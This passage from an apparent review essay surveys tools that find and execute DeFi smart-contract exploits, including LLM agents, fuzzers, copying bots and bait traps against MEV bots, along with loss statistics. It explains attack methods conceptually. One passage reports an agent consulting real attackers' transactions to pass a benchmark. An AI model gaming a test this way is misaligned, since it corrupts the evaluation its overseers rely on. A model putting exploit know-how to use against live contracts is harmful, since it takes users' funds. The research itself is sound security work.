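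The A1 paper also examines the ten incidents that A1 never solved. Several attacks required repeated transfers to and from a pool, in a particular order and with finely tuned amounts. The models sometimes picked the right pool but couldn't work out the order or the amounts. In the SUT case, many attempts failed because the models looked for the wrong type of pool. The HPAY attack needed time to pass between steps, which A1's test setup didn't naturally allow. None of these explanations involves other people's behavior.

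A1 showed the same weakness across all 36 incidents. Its runs succeeded 40 percent of the time when a contract let strangers use functions meant for its managers, but only 12 percent of the time when the flaw was in a token's effect on a pool's accounts. CPMM-Exploiter had reproduced most of the past attacks of the second kind that its designers tested it on.

Gervais and Zhou argue that language models have an advantage when an attack needs several roles, and that fuzzers would struggle with such attacks. In one incident, anyone could become the administrator of a token called sgETH. A1's first attempt failed because it didn't have the administrator's rights. Its second obtained them and created new tokens, but couldn't sell them on any exchange. The third redeemed them through the protocol itself for 2.36 ETH. In another incident, A1 abused an auction's refunds by outbidding itself. Both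 attacks involve several roles, but the attacker plays all of them and doesn't have to predict anyone. Neither incident is in the shared set, and Gervais and Zhou didn't run a fuzzer on either, so their claim about fuzzers is untested.

### SCONE-bench and a search for new flaws

Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran a much larger test in a fellowship project at the AI company Anthropic. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025 on three blockchains. An agent gets the contract's code and state, an hour to work, and a forked chain to test exploits on. It succeeds if it gains at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's native currency.

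Ten models each had eight tries at each contract. Of the 405 contracts, 207 (51 percent) were exploited by at least one model, for a simulated total of $550.1 million. A separate analysis limited the role of memory by covering only contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Three models together exploited 19 of these (56 percent), for up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92 percent of that money.

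Agents that solved the same problem sometimes made very different amounts. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus went on to attack other pools and tokens with the same flaw.

Xiao and colleagues then ran two models on 2,849 recently deployed token contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, and the exploits were worth $3,694 in simulation. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, leaving $218 before labor costs.

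The more valuable flaw was in a function meant to estimate a user's rewards. Its developers had forgotten to mark it as read-only, and each call credited the caller with extra tokens. Someone who understood the function's purpose would immediately find this suspicious, but a fuzzer could probably have found the flaw too, because Verite treats tokens received for nothing as a warning sign. The other flaw let anyone claim trading fees if a token's creator hadn't named a recipient.

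The margin also assumes that nobody else gets there first. Gervais and Zhou offer a simple model of a race in which an attacker and a defender scan the same contracts and each has an even chance of winning. The attacker's expected gain per contract is

ρV/2 − c,

where ρ is the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw, V is the value of an exploit and c is the cost of a scan. If one contract in 1,000 is exploitable and a scan costs $3, the attacker breaks even when an exploit is worth $6,000. A defender who receives a 10 percent reward needs $60,000. Under the same even odds, the $218 gain from the scan would become an expected loss of about $1,600. Rivals were certainly active. A real attacker exploited the fee flaw four days after the agents found it, and an independent rescuer recovered the money at risk from the other one.

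### Naming a flaw and building the exploit

Finding a flaw doesn't guarantee a profit from it. *EvoPoC* demonstrates this with a token that withheld part of each transfer fee and paid it out later, in a way that could unbalance a pool. GPT-5 had five runs of up to five attempts each. In a second test, it also received structured notes on how such tokens and pools work, how they fail and what steps attackers use.

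| Stage reached | Plain prompt | With the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the flaw | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Explained its cause | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Devised an attack | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Produced a working exploit | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The example above covers only one token, chosen to illustrate a point. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Park and Gleason tested GPT-5.4 on 20 price manipulation attacks from Ethereum. They gave it a standard coding agent's tools and asked it to find the price manipulation flaw in each contract and exploit it for more than $100. Park and Gleason work for a16z crypto, which invests in cryptocurrency companies and so has a stake in how safe DeFi appears.

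The language model succeeded in ten cases, but Park and Gleason found that it had looked up the real attackers' transactions and used them as a guide. After they cut off its access to later blocks, it succeeded in two. They then wrote guidance based on all 20 attacks, covering every type of flaw in the test, and the number of successes rose to 14.

In every failure, the agent had identified the flaw. In one case, the attack needed two cooperating contracts that borrowed repeatedly from each other's positions, but the agent assessed each lending market separately and concluded that none would cover the cost of the manipulation. In another, the profit came from borrowing back the collateral, but the agent looked only for other assets to take. In a third, it found the right strategy and the protocol's limit on price movements, but wrongly estimated that no profitable trade would fit within that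 limit.

An optimizer like the one Qin and colleagues used could have checked that last estimate. The agent also gave up less often after Park and Gleason lowered the profit target from $10,000 to $100, which suggests that bad arithmetic caused some of the failures.

However, the instructions had told the agent what kind of flaw to look for. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave no such hint in its detection test, which drew on 541 past incidents. The best system, using GPT-5.5, correctly identified both the type of flaw and the function containing it in 37.5 percent of cases. A separate test on 200 incidents supplied both facts and asked for an exploit. The same system made, on average, 43.7 percent of the real attacker's profit, with any larger profit counted as 100 percent. Identifying a flaw is therefore harder than the smaller experiments suggest, and much of the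 work of building a profitable exploit remains after the flaw is identified.

These failures may not last. GPT-5.2 scored 17.5 percent on the exploit test, and GPT-5.4 scored 43.3 percent. Xiao and colleagues report that the share of newer contracts that models could exploit rose from 2 to 56 percent in a year.

### Adding execution and profit checks

EvoPoC turns the notes from its small test into a permanent store, which a language model compiles from audit reports and accounts of past attacks. The store's three layers cover what contracts do, how they fail and the steps attackers take. Given a new contract, the model selects relevant entries from each layer and drafts a plan.

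The plan must then pass two checks. The model traces the conditions the contract would impose on each step, and a constraint solver looks for inputs that satisfy them all. If it finds any, the model writes the exploit and estimates how the attacker's holdings would change, using optimistic assumptions to avoid rejecting a good plan. Exploits that pass both checks run on a forked chain. In one comparison, the checks reduced the average number of runs on the fork from 13.8 to 2.3 and the time from 309 seconds to 117. In another, they removed all eight false alarms and kept all 22 real exploits.

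*EvoPoC* reports that its tool reproduced 85 of 88 past attacks with the combined results of several models, and 79 with the best single model. It solved 50 of 52 incidents from earlier fuzzer tests, compared with 25 for Verite and ten for ItyFuzz, so it solved at least 25 that Verite missed. It also solved all ten incidents that A1 had failed to solve, though it failed on SafeMoon, which A1 had solved. These results are the best evidence that a system with a language model can find exploits that existing fuzzers cannot.

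The comparison isn't perfectly fair. The fuzzers' results probably come from Kong and colleagues' experiment, since ItyFuzz's total profit is the same in both, so the tools may not have run under the same conditions. EvoPoC's profit figures are also doubtful. Of the $116.2 million it reports, $63.8 million comes from Uwerx, almost 200 times what the real attacker took there.

Removing parts of the store shows what each contributed. With GPT-5, the full tool detected 82 flaws and exploited 69. Without the layer of attack steps, it detected 80 but exploited only one. With only that layer, it detected 17 and exploited 11. With no store, it detected 16 and exploited none. This last result probably understates what a model can do without a store, because A1 has none and still solved 15 of the 31 incidents on which *EvoPoC* compares the two tools.

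To test another tool's warning, V2E identifies the functions that could affect the suspicious code, and a language model uses them to write an exploit. V2E runs the exploit and uses a fixed rule to check whether it triggered the flaw. For example, an exploit of an unprotected withdrawal has to transfer money to the sender. The model then judges from the changes in balances whether the attacker profited. If the exploit fails, V2E finds the line of code that stopped it and has the model try again.

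*V2E* reports a test on 264 contracts in which its tool confirmed 102 of 124 exploitable flaws and correctly dismissed 71 of 140 false alarms. The tool wrongly confirmed nine and left most of the remaining cases for a person to check. Using the language model instead of fixed rules to judge whether a flaw had been triggered raised the number of wrong confirmations from nine to 91. Removing detailed feedback from failed runs reduced the number of correct confirmations from 102 to 37. Some of the tool's failures occurred because the model couldn't do the exact calculations required.

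V2E covers five types of coding error and does not handle price manipulation. Like EvoPoC, it gets much of its reliability from using a model to propose attacks and mechanical checks to do as much of the testing as possible.

### What knowledge the models may have used

A language model could add an understanding of what code is for, a memory of past attacks, or an ability to predict what people will do. The experiments don't test these equally.

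The rewards calculator shows how understanding a contract's purpose could help. A function's name suggests what it should do, and a mismatch with what it actually does is a good place to look for an exploit. Understanding the purpose involves some knowledge of minds, since a contract's purpose is whatever its designer wanted. A model that reasons about what the designer wanted isn't strictly mind-blind, but a model could also spot the mismatch using a learned statistical link between names and behavior. EvoPoC sometimes reports a deliberately open function as a flaw, because the code doesn't always show what the developer meant.

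None of these experiments separately measures how much it helps to understand a contract's purpose. EvoPoC's ablation comes closest, but it removed both the descriptions of what contracts do and the list of common failures, so the large drop in detection could come from either. A cleaner test would replace every name in a contract with a meaningless one, leave the code working, and measure how many exploits the model still found.

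Gervais and Zhou tested more directly whether the models relied on memory. They took eight incidents that A1 had solved on its first attempt, deleted all the functions from the contracts and asked the models to find the flaws. In three cases, at least one model confidently named the right flaw. One was Uranium, which accounted for $8.59 million of A1's $9.33 million in simulated profit. OpenAI's o3-pro described the exact error there, in code that it couldn't see. In four other cases, no model made even a good guess. That is weaker evidence against memory, because a model that doesn't recall an attack from the contract's name might still recall it from the full code.

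Huang and colleagues compared incidents from before and after the models' training data ended. On the newer incidents, Claude Opus 4.7's detection score fell from 36.3 to 20.9 percent, while its exploit score fell less, from 44.9 to 38.8 percent. Published accounts of an attack in its training data would help a model recognize the flaw, but it would still have to write a working exploit. Newer incidents may also be harder for other reasons, so memory may not explain all of the decline.

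In *Beyond Copying* (2026), Peng, Huang and colleagues altered the contracts instead. They changed the conditions for reaching a flaw, such as by requiring the user to register first, so that the original attack failed but an adapted one still worked. They gave six models published answers and asked them to detect, exploit or repair the flaws. The changes lowered the average success rate by 10.9 percentage points. Copying therefore explains some of the models' success on familiar contracts, but the models could often adapt what they had copied.

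Knowing general attack techniques is different from remembering specific attacks. EvoPoC's designers say they kept the test incidents out of its knowledge store, yet it produced only one exploit without the general attack steps. Park and Gleason's guidance had a similar effect, although they derived it from the test cases. In both experiments, the missing knowledge was how to combine loans, trades and transfers. CPMM-Exploiter's designers had supplied the same kind of knowledge as fixed rules.

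None of the experiments tests whether predicting people helps. Xiao and colleagues excluded attacks that relied on social engineering or stolen keys, and Gervais and Zhou excluded those that needed private keys or special permissions. Nearly all of Huang and colleagues' cases fit into a single transaction, and none is a governance attack. A language model may be good at predicting people, but that can't improve its score on a forked chain, where nobody else is acting.

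Some of *V2E*'s tests include other users, but these users follow a script. In one, a user submits the answer to a puzzle and an attacker can steal the reward by submitting the same answer first. The language model tended to place the attacker's move after the user's, when the reward had already been claimed. *V2E* corrected this with a fixed operation that swaps the order of the two moves.

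## Results on live blockchains: new finds, copying bots and bait

In the tests on past attacks, researchers started from a contract they knew had been robbed and a block just before the robbery. In a search of a live blockchain, they don't know which contract or block to examine, and there may be no profitable attack to find.

An early experiment with DeFiPoser came fairly close to those conditions. Zhou and colleagues replayed 150 days of Ethereum's history, from December 2019 to May 2020, and ran two tools that searched for profitable trades whenever the relevant markets changed. They did not mark in advance which blocks contained an opportunity. The tools could combine 96 actions to trade 25 assets on the exchanges Uniswap and Bancor and on MakerDAO, the platform that issues the dollar token DAI.

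### Loops, and plans that aren't loops

The first tool looks for arbitrage. Suppose one unit of token A buys 2 of B, one B buys 3 of C, and one C buys 0.175 of A. A trader who goes around this loop multiplies their holdings by 2 × 3 × 0.175 = 1.05, a gain of 5 percent. Standard algorithms for finding the cheapest route through a network could find such loops, except that they add costs and don't multiply prices. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave each trade the cost

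w = −log(price).

If each trade's weight is minus the logarithm of its price, the weights around a loop add up to minus the logarithm of the product of the prices. This sum is negative exactly when the product is more than 1. In the example, the weights are −0.69, −1.10 and 1.74, which add up to −0.05. An arbitrage opportunity is therefore a loop with a negative total weight, or negative cycle, which the textbook Bellman-Ford-Moore algorithm detects.

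The prices hold only for very small trades. Once the tool has a loop, it raises the amount until the revenue stops growing, updates the prices and searches again. It takes the first loop it finds, so it can miss a more valuable one. In one block, it made a trade worth 0.11 ETH and so spoiled an overlapping one worth 0.20 ETH.

The second tool uses a theorem prover and can handle plans that aren't loops, such as the bZx attack of 15 February 2020. The attacker put ETH into a leveraged bet and got nothing tradable back, but the bet moved the price of WBTC. Before the bet, a trader who bought WBTC and sold it again would have recovered only about 75 percent of their ETH, so a search for profitable loops would have found nothing.

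There are about 7.4 billion sequences of two to five actions. Zhou and colleagues' rules for discarding unpromising ones left 600. For example, a sequence must begin and end with the asset in which the trader counts profit, and can't reverse a trade immediately after making it. For each remaining sequence, the tool uses the prover to check whether any choice of amounts would raise the trader's balance by Z. It first tries widely spaced values of Z to find a range containing the largest possible gain, then repeatedly halves that range.

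| | Arbitrage tool | Theorem prover |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated weekly revenue (ETH) | 191.48 | 72.44 |
| Total over 150 days (ETH) | 4,103.22 | 1,552.32 |
| Largest single trade (ETH) | 81.31 | 22.40 |
| Average time per block (seconds) | 6.43 | 5.39 |

A new block arrived about every 13.5 seconds, so both tools were usually fast enough to use live. The prover's formulas were less reliable. Zhou and colleagues confirmed only 43 percent of the revenue it had predicted when they executed its trades on the real contracts.

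The weekly figures mostly measure ordinary arbitrage, which Zhou and colleagues consider benign because it keeps prices in line across markets. The figures also don't account for other traders' reactions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that other traders would probably watch what the tools did and adjust, and that competitors using the same tools would split the revenue.

To test the tool on bZx, the team added two actions to its model, borrowing WBTC from Compound and opening the leveraged bet. They then replayed the blockchain from the day bZx created its contract for such bets. The attack had been possible for 69 days before anyone carried it out. Its profit would have peaked about a day before the real attack, at 2,291.02 ETH, nearly twice what the attacker made.

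In early 2020, a large sum was available for more than two months to a program that could find it in seconds. But Zhou and colleagues chose the two extra actions because they knew how the attack had worked, and the model couldn't have represented the attack without those actions. The tools' other finds in the 150 days were each worth less than 4 percent as much.

A trader could also lose an opportunity that large to a miner. Zhou and colleagues calculated that a miner with a tenth of Ethereum's computing power would gain by discarding the latest block and mining a replacement if the trade in it was worth more than four times the normal block reward. The bZx trade was worth 874 times the reward. Ethereum replaced its miners with validators in September 2022, so that threshold no longer applies.

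DeFiPoser's prover requires someone to write out each platform's rules. *Lanturn* (2023) avoids this by treating contracts as black boxes. It proposes an order and amounts for a set of transactions, which can include other users' pending ones. It then runs them on a copy of the blockchain's state and learns from the resulting gain what to try next. On past data from large exchanges and a lending platform, it found more value than bots had extracted. It represents other users only as transactions to reorder, and doesn't let them withdraw or change those transactions in response.

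### New flaws worth very little

Several of the tools from earlier sections have also found flaws that nobody had reported. CPMM-Exploiter found 18 exploits on deployed tokens, worth $12,900 in total, or about $700 each on average. FORAY found ten vulnerabilities, and auditors found six with Verite. The scan of token contracts by language models found two flaws, worth $3,694.

The same kinds of tool earned far more on past attacks, with $18.3 million for Verite and $550.1 million for the models tested on SCONE-bench. Part of the difference is that the benchmarks contain contracts already known to be exploitable, and part is that the live searches were narrow. CPMM-Exploiter looks for one type of flaw, and the language models searched only recently deployed tokens.

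The gap would probably remain even without those differences. A benchmark adds up thefts over several years, and it usually includes a contract because the contract held enough money to attract a thief. A live search finds only currently open flaws. If a contract holds millions, someone is likely to exploit or repair its flaw soon, whereas a flaw in a nearly empty contract can stay open for years because nobody gains much by exploiting it. At any given time, most open flaws should therefore yield little money, even if lucrative ones appear regularly.

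The 69 days at bZx show that very profitable opportunities could stay open for a long time in 2020. When the language-model scan was run later, a real attacker exploited one of the two flaws the models had found within four days. Two cases can't establish a trend, but they are consistent with other searchers now taking the easy gains quickly.

Researchers could separate these explanations by running a tool on every block of a past year, without giving it any victim's address, and counting how many of that year's thefts it found before the thieves did. DeFiPoser's replay was a test of this kind, but it covered only three platforms and needed the extra actions to find the bZx attack.

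Small profits on live contracts are a poor measure of the tools' value to defenders. A flaw that an auditor finds before deployment yields no profit, but it might later have cost customers a great deal of money. Quantstamp, a company that audits contracts, has adopted FlashSyn, and Verite's six finds also came from audits. Auditors searching before deployment don't have to compete with rivals or guess where to look. They can also ask the developers which functions are relevant, whereas FlashSyn's testers took that list from the real attacks. bZx's staff could have added the two missing actions to DeFiPoser's model without foreseeing the attack, because one of those actions was a bZx product.

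One search before launch isn't enough, however. The bZx plan depended on the size of a Uniswap pool and the money available to borrow, both of which changed from day to day. A contract can pass an audit and later become unsafe when a pool it relies on shrinks. DeFiPoser took only a few seconds per block, which suggests that a protocol's developers could keep searching after launch, at least for a model of that size.

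### Copying a pending transaction

A bot can also profit from an exploit someone else found, by copying the pending transaction and paying a higher fee to go first.

The simplest copying bots replace the sender's address with their own. Traders responded by routing their trades through private contracts that refuse calls from unapproved addresses. *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (Qin, Livshits and colleagues, 2023) presents APE, a tool built to test whether a bot could get past such protections automatically.

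APE first runs the pending transaction unchanged, recording which instructions execute and which accounts end up richer. It then runs the transaction from the copier's address and looks for where the two runs diverge, such as at a check on who is calling. If it finds such a point, it builds altered versions of the contracts involved, which follow the original path and pay the copier. Finally, it checks on the latest blockchain state that the operation earns more than it costs. The process takes 0.07 seconds on average and doesn't require working out what the transaction is for or why someone sent it.

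Qin and colleagues applied it to every transaction on two blockchains from August 2021 through July 2022.

| | Ethereum | Binance Smart Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions examined | 431 million | 2.37 billion |
| Copied by replacing the address | 43,979 | 516,128 |
| Profit from these | $13.87 million | $13.25 million |
| Further transactions copied by altering contracts | 26,127 | 52,799 |
| Profit from these | $135.08 million | $29.45 million |

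About half of the combined $191.7 million came from copies of 35 known attacks, 13 of them on Ethereum. The most profitable copy, of an attack on the protocol Popsicle Finance, earned $20.25 million. The original attack reportedly made more, because APE converts everything to ETH and a sale that large pushes the price down.

APE also found five previously undisclosed flaws, worth $31.53 million. Nearly all of that came from one contract design, which sent its money to whatever destination the caller named. APE replaces the destination in any transaction it copies, and here the replacement worked. Qin and colleagues recognized the flaw when examining the results by hand. On Ethereum alone, this design exposed $28.58 million, more than 2,000 times the total from CPMM-Exploiter's 18 exploits. Deposits arrived over the year and soon moved on, so a search of the contract on a single day might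 have found almost nothing in it.

These profits assume a copier who sees every pending transaction and can always go first, and both assumptions are optimistic. Ten of the 12 copied Ethereum transactions from self-described rescuers had reached miners through private channels, where an ordinary bot couldn't have read them. Rival copiers would also spend much of the profit bidding against each other to go first.

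APE's speed is better established. Qin and colleagues ran it live on Ethereum for 26 days without submitting any transactions. It detected 4,045 chances to copy a transaction and had 99.68 percent of the attacks ready before the next block arrived.

One of APE's limits is that it can't work out what an input is for, which requires no understanding of other people. Qin and colleagues describe a contract that pays out its balance to anyone who supplies a valid signature made with their own key. A person who saw someone else withdraw the money would realize that they could do the same by signing with their own key, but APE would fail. It also can't copy a plan spread over several independent transactions.

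APE therefore takes money without modeling anyone, but it depends on people or programs that have already found the attacks it copies. Qin and colleagues state that it can't create new ones. Its profits are strong evidence that a system with no model of other minds can execute an exploit in a race against others, but they provide no evidence about whether such a system can find one.

An operator who assembles blocks could use the same method defensively, copying an attack to take the money first and return it to the victim. In principle, this would have stopped all 35 known attacks. But APE copies whatever is profitable, and 55 of its 100 most profitable cases on Ethereum were arbitrage or purchases of discounted collateral. Someone would have to decide which transactions were thefts and who should get the money back. The operator would also need a reason to return the money. Qin and colleagues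 suggest a reward but leave its design to later work. Attackers who expected to be copied could switch to private channels, as the rescuers did.

### Rebuilding an attack afterward

APE produces working copies of attacks but doesn't explain them. *From Transactions to Exploits* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents TracExp, a tool for the slower job of turning an attack transaction into a program that people can read and rerun. TracExp starts from a record of every instruction that ran, more than 132 million for one theft of about $737,000. It isolates the attacker's part, then combines the attacker's compiled code with values from the run to recover a readable outline. A language model turns this outline into an exploit, which TracExp runs to check whether the same money moves, and revises if not.

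TracExp produced exploits for 93 percent of 321 attacks from a 20-month period, at an average cost of $0.07. Su and colleagues report that 58.78 percent were directly verifiable. About half of real attacks had no public reproduction, and the team contributed 33 new reproductions in two days.

TracExp can also work on a pending transaction, but a run takes nearly five minutes on average, and an attack on Ethereum would normally be over by then. It is more useful to a developer who has to repair the contract, or to researchers who want more test cases. Like APE, it doesn't need to model how the attacker thinks. It recovers what the attacker did, which is enough to repeat the theft on a fork.

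### Baiting other bots

In April 2023, bots that carry out sandwich attacks lost about $25 million in roughly 12 seconds. US prosecutors charged two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, with wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. A jury deadlocked, and a year later, on 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*.

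The case depended on how Ethereum blocks are assembled. A sandwich bot sends a builder a bundle containing its own purchase, another user's pending trade and its own sale. The builder assembles a block, and an intermediary called a relay tells a validator how much the block pays. The relay reveals the contents only after the validator signs.

According to the indictment, which the *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024) summarizes, the brothers ran validators and submitted eight "lure" transactions that the bots would try to sandwich. The bots committed about $25 million to buying the same tokens first. The brothers' validator then sent the relay an invalid signature, and a flaw in the relay's code made it reveal the block anyway. The brothers replaced the lures with their own sales, which took the money the bots had just paid in. Prosecutors described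 the tokens left to the bots as effectively worthless.

The bots' owners seem to have anticipated something like this. According to the indictment, the bundles included conditions that allowed the first purchase only if the lure came immediately after it. The defense pointed out that the indictment never explains why the purchases went ahead anyway.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* alleges that the brothers planned for months and "learned the trading behaviors" of their victims. The indictment, as quoted in Blockworks' *DOJ charges 2 brothers tied to $25M attack on MEV bots last year*, also alleges that they knew which transactions would make the victims' bots respond.

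A second trap, in June 2026, relied even more on a bot's habits. Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot* describes how an attacker created fake tokens and let a well-known sandwich bot make small, real profits from them over 97 blocks, or about 20 minutes. During these trades, the bot gave the attacker's contracts permission to spend its real tokens and never withdrew it. The attacker then used that permission to take $7.5 million.

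Under the definition of a mind-blind system, a search that predicted how a bot would react to a lure would already be modeling another agent's reactions. But a trading bot is a program, and if its code were public, its reactions would be rules like those of any contract. Bots' code is usually private, but an attacker can learn a fixed response by sending transactions and recording what happens, much as FlashSyn learns what a contract does by calling it many times. A program could search for lures using a behavioral regularity such as "the bot tries to sandwich any trade that would yield a profit", without representing anything the bot or its owner believes.

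The bot's behavior stays regular only until its owner changes the code. In the 2026 trap, the owner had 20 minutes to notice a run of profits from unfamiliar tokens. Betting that they wouldn't is a crude prediction about a person, which a program could make by assuming a fixed reaction time. The program would need a richer model if the owner suspected a trap and secretly changed the bot's limits, or left it running as bait for the attacker.

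None of the search tools described so far includes even a simple table of bots' responses. DeFiPoser assumes that other traders don't react, and APE assumes that its victims don't know it exists. Adding such a table would be a modest extension, but people devised both traps, and no experiment has yet shown a program inventing one.

The acquittal doesn't settle whether anyone can deceive a program, because it depended on what the brothers had communicated. According to Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), Clarke found that the brothers hadn't promised the bots that the lures would appear in a particular bundle, and that the lures did run on the blockchain less than a minute later. She contrasted this with spoofing, in which a trader on a regulated market places orders they intend to cancel, which the market's rules forbid. Protos' *Code is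 Law* reports that she called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment" with no terms of use. She also said she wasn't deciding whether the brothers' conduct was right.

The defense had argued that Ethereum's users deliberately built a system in which nobody has to guess a trading partner's intentions, because public code determines what happens. That is largely true of a call to a contract. The sandwich bots were an exception because they reacted to transactions that someone else had chosen to send, and their calculations didn't include why anyone would offer them such a good trade. A copier like APE could be vulnerable in the same way. Its final check shows that a transaction is profitable on the current state, but if the original's sender can change that state before the copy runs, the transaction may be bait designed to pass the check.

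## Surveys of losses: how much theft lies within reach of these tools

The test sets for these tools mostly left out thefts that used stolen keys or deception, so estimating how much real theft they could account for requires a list of thefts compiled without the tools in mind.

### Flash-loan attacks

FlashSyn and similar tools look for attacks that use flash loans. Tim Hall of the University of Winchester and Remo Stieger counted such attacks in *Flash in the pan*, an article in the *Journal of Financial Crime*. Chowdhary (2026) reports their main figures in *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits*. Hall and Stieger scanned 20.63 billion transactions on seven blockchains and found 72 flash-loan attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, with losses of $1.211 billion. Over the same period, they identified 254 successful DeFi attacks of all kinds,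 with losses of $6.568 billion.

Attacks that used flash loans made up 28 percent of the attacks and 18.4 percent of the losses. They took $16.8 million on average, compared with $29.4 million for attacks without flash loans.

Hall and Stieger also separated attacks that manipulated a price from attacks on flaws in a protocol's logic. Logic exploits caused 28 percent of flash-loan losses up to January 2022 and 55 percent afterward. The lending platform Euler's loss of $197 million in March 2023 may explain much of the rise, since it made up 16 percent of all flash-loan losses in the study. The shift matters more to a tool that only looks for manipulated prices than to a search for profit, which scores both kinds of attack the same way.

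The share of losses within the tools' reach could be lower than 18.4 percent. A flash loan only provides the money, and working out what to do with it may still be too hard for a program. FlashSyn failed on two of the 16 real flash-loan attacks in its test. Hall and Stieger's total also includes a $181 million governance attack, in which the attacker had to win a vote. Without it, the flash-loan share of losses falls to 15.7 percent.

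The flash-loan total isn't an upper bound either, because many flaws can be exploited without borrowing. Verite emptied the SUT pool using a rounding error and no capital. ItyFuzz found the flaw behind the Nomad Bridge theft, which was equal to about 3 percent of all the losses Hall and Stieger counted. A rich attacker could also have carried out some of the 72 attacks with their own money, and those attacks would then have been left out of the total despite being just as easy to find.

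### Two studies of older tools

Two studies from 2023 are good evidence that the automated tools of the time missed most real attacks, but neither tested a tool that searches for profitable attacks.

In *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues collected 462 serious bugs from public auditing contests and 54 from reports of exploits in the first half of 2022. They kept only bugs that a remote user could exploit through the contract, which excluded thefts by insiders, traps that victims must be lured into, and attacks involving systems outside the blockchain. That left 341 bugs from contests and 44 from exploit reports. Of those 44, 28 were real attacks and 16 were flaws that researchers had reported for a reward.

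The team then listed 37 existing detection methods and the 17 types of bug they covered, and called any bug outside those types "machine unauditable". This definition favored the tools, because it assumed that each would find every bug of the types it covered. Even so, 79.5 percent of the bugs in each set were unauditable (271 of 341 and 35 of 44).

The main reason was that the tools couldn't recognize the damage. Most checked for a few general signs of trouble, such as a contract calling itself in a loop, which few bugs in financial logic produce. Price manipulation accounted for 12 of the 35 unauditable exploits, more than any other type. DeFiPoser had already searched for profitable price manipulation in 2021, but it wasn't on the list of 37 methods, and neither were ItyFuzz, FlashSyn, FORAY or Verite.

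One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows how much the definition depends on the kind of tool. Redacted Cartel, a DeFi project, had a token whose owners could authorize other people to spend their tokens. A mistake in the code let a stranger acquire an authorization that an owner had given to someone else. Zhang and colleagues considered the bug hard to detect because a reviewer had to understand what the authorizations were for. A search for profit would only have to try a transfer of zero tokens followed by a real one, and check whether it had gained money. But it would also need the addresses of an owner and of somebody the owner had authorized, and the need for inputs of that kind caused many of Verite's failures.

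In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2023) ran five tools on contracts from past incidents. They kept 127 of the 181 incidents that Zhou, Xiong and colleagues had compiled, choosing those that involved flaws in contracts or protocol design. These 127 had caused losses of $2.33 billion. They ran Slither, Mythril, Oyente, ConFuzzius and Solhint, which all work without human input, and allowed each tool an hour per contract.

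Only 32 of the attacks exploited a type of flaw that any of the five tools checked for. The tools detected 11 of them, which caused $149.8 million in losses, so the tools could have prevented about 9 percent of the attacks and 6 percent of the total losses. All 11 were reentrancy attacks, and Slither found every one. None of the tools checked for manipulated price oracles, which were involved in 29 attacks.

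Chaliasos and colleagues estimated that another class of tools, which check rules written by a person, might have prevented 47 of the attacks, worth $1.12 billion, but they didn't run those tools. The estimate suggests that many of the failures came from having no rule to check, a gap that the rule "nobody can profit" partly fills. Like Zhang and colleagues, they tested no attack synthesizers, profit-seeking fuzzers or language models.

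### Losses by cause since 2022

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) has the most useful breakdown for an estimate. Beyer, who works for an auditing company, sorted 218 thefts in the archive of the news site rekt.news by their main cause. The thefts date from January 2022 to March 2026 and total $7.76 billion. Unlike Hall and Stieger's list, Beyer's includes thefts from centralized exchanges, the companies that hold tokens for their customers.

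These causes can be grouped into three counts, each of which includes the one before:

- The narrow count takes only price manipulation ($666 million) and flash-loan attacks ($266 million), which are closest to what the attack synthesizers look for.
- The middle count adds logic errors ($298 million), arithmetic errors ($288 million) and reentrancy ($256 million). Fuzzers and other tools have reproduced attacks of all these types.
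- The broad count adds failures of access control, exploits of bridges between blockchains, and flaws in checking signatures.

The broad count needs a correction for the $624 million theft from the Ronin bridge. Beyer describes it as a theft of keys, but he can't have classified it that way in his table, where all of 2022's losses from keys, deception, compromised suppliers and governance attacks total $502 million. Of the remaining categories, only access control ($994 million) and price manipulation are large enough to include it, and access control is far more likely. Moving Ronin leaves $370 million for access control. With $593 million for bridges and $516 million for signatures, the broad count comes to $3,253 million.

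The table shows each count's share of all the thefts. The figures in parentheses exclude the 24 thefts from centralized exchanges, worth $2,284 million, and are based on the assumption that none of these falls within the three counts. Beyer gives key theft and phishing as the typical causes at exchanges.

| Count | Incidents | Share of incidents | Losses | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 48 | 22% (25%) | $932 million | 12% (17%) |
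| Middle | 106 | 49% (55%) | $1,774 million | 23% (32%) |
| Broad | 141 | 65% (73%) | $3,253 million | 42% (59%) |

The middle count seems the fairest description of what the tools look for, though its boundary is arbitrary in places. It excludes the Nomad Bridge theft, which ItyFuzz reproduced, because Beyer classifies that theft as a signature flaw. Including Nomad would raise its share of losses to 25 percent.

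### How a few thefts decide the dollar figure

The eight largest of Beyer's 218 thefts account for 50.6 percent of the losses. Seven of them are outside the middle count. The exception is Cetus, an exchange that lost $223 million to an arithmetic error. The largest was the $1.43 billion theft from the exchange Bybit, whose staff approved a disguised transaction.

An even larger theft, in October 2026, came after Beyer's data ended. Binance lost about $6.3 billion, according to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026). Binance's preliminary finding is that the intruder got in through an engineer's laptop. The next table shows how the middle count's share changes depending on how these few cases are treated.

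| Thefts included | Share of incidents | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Beyer's 218 without the eight largest | 50% | 40% |
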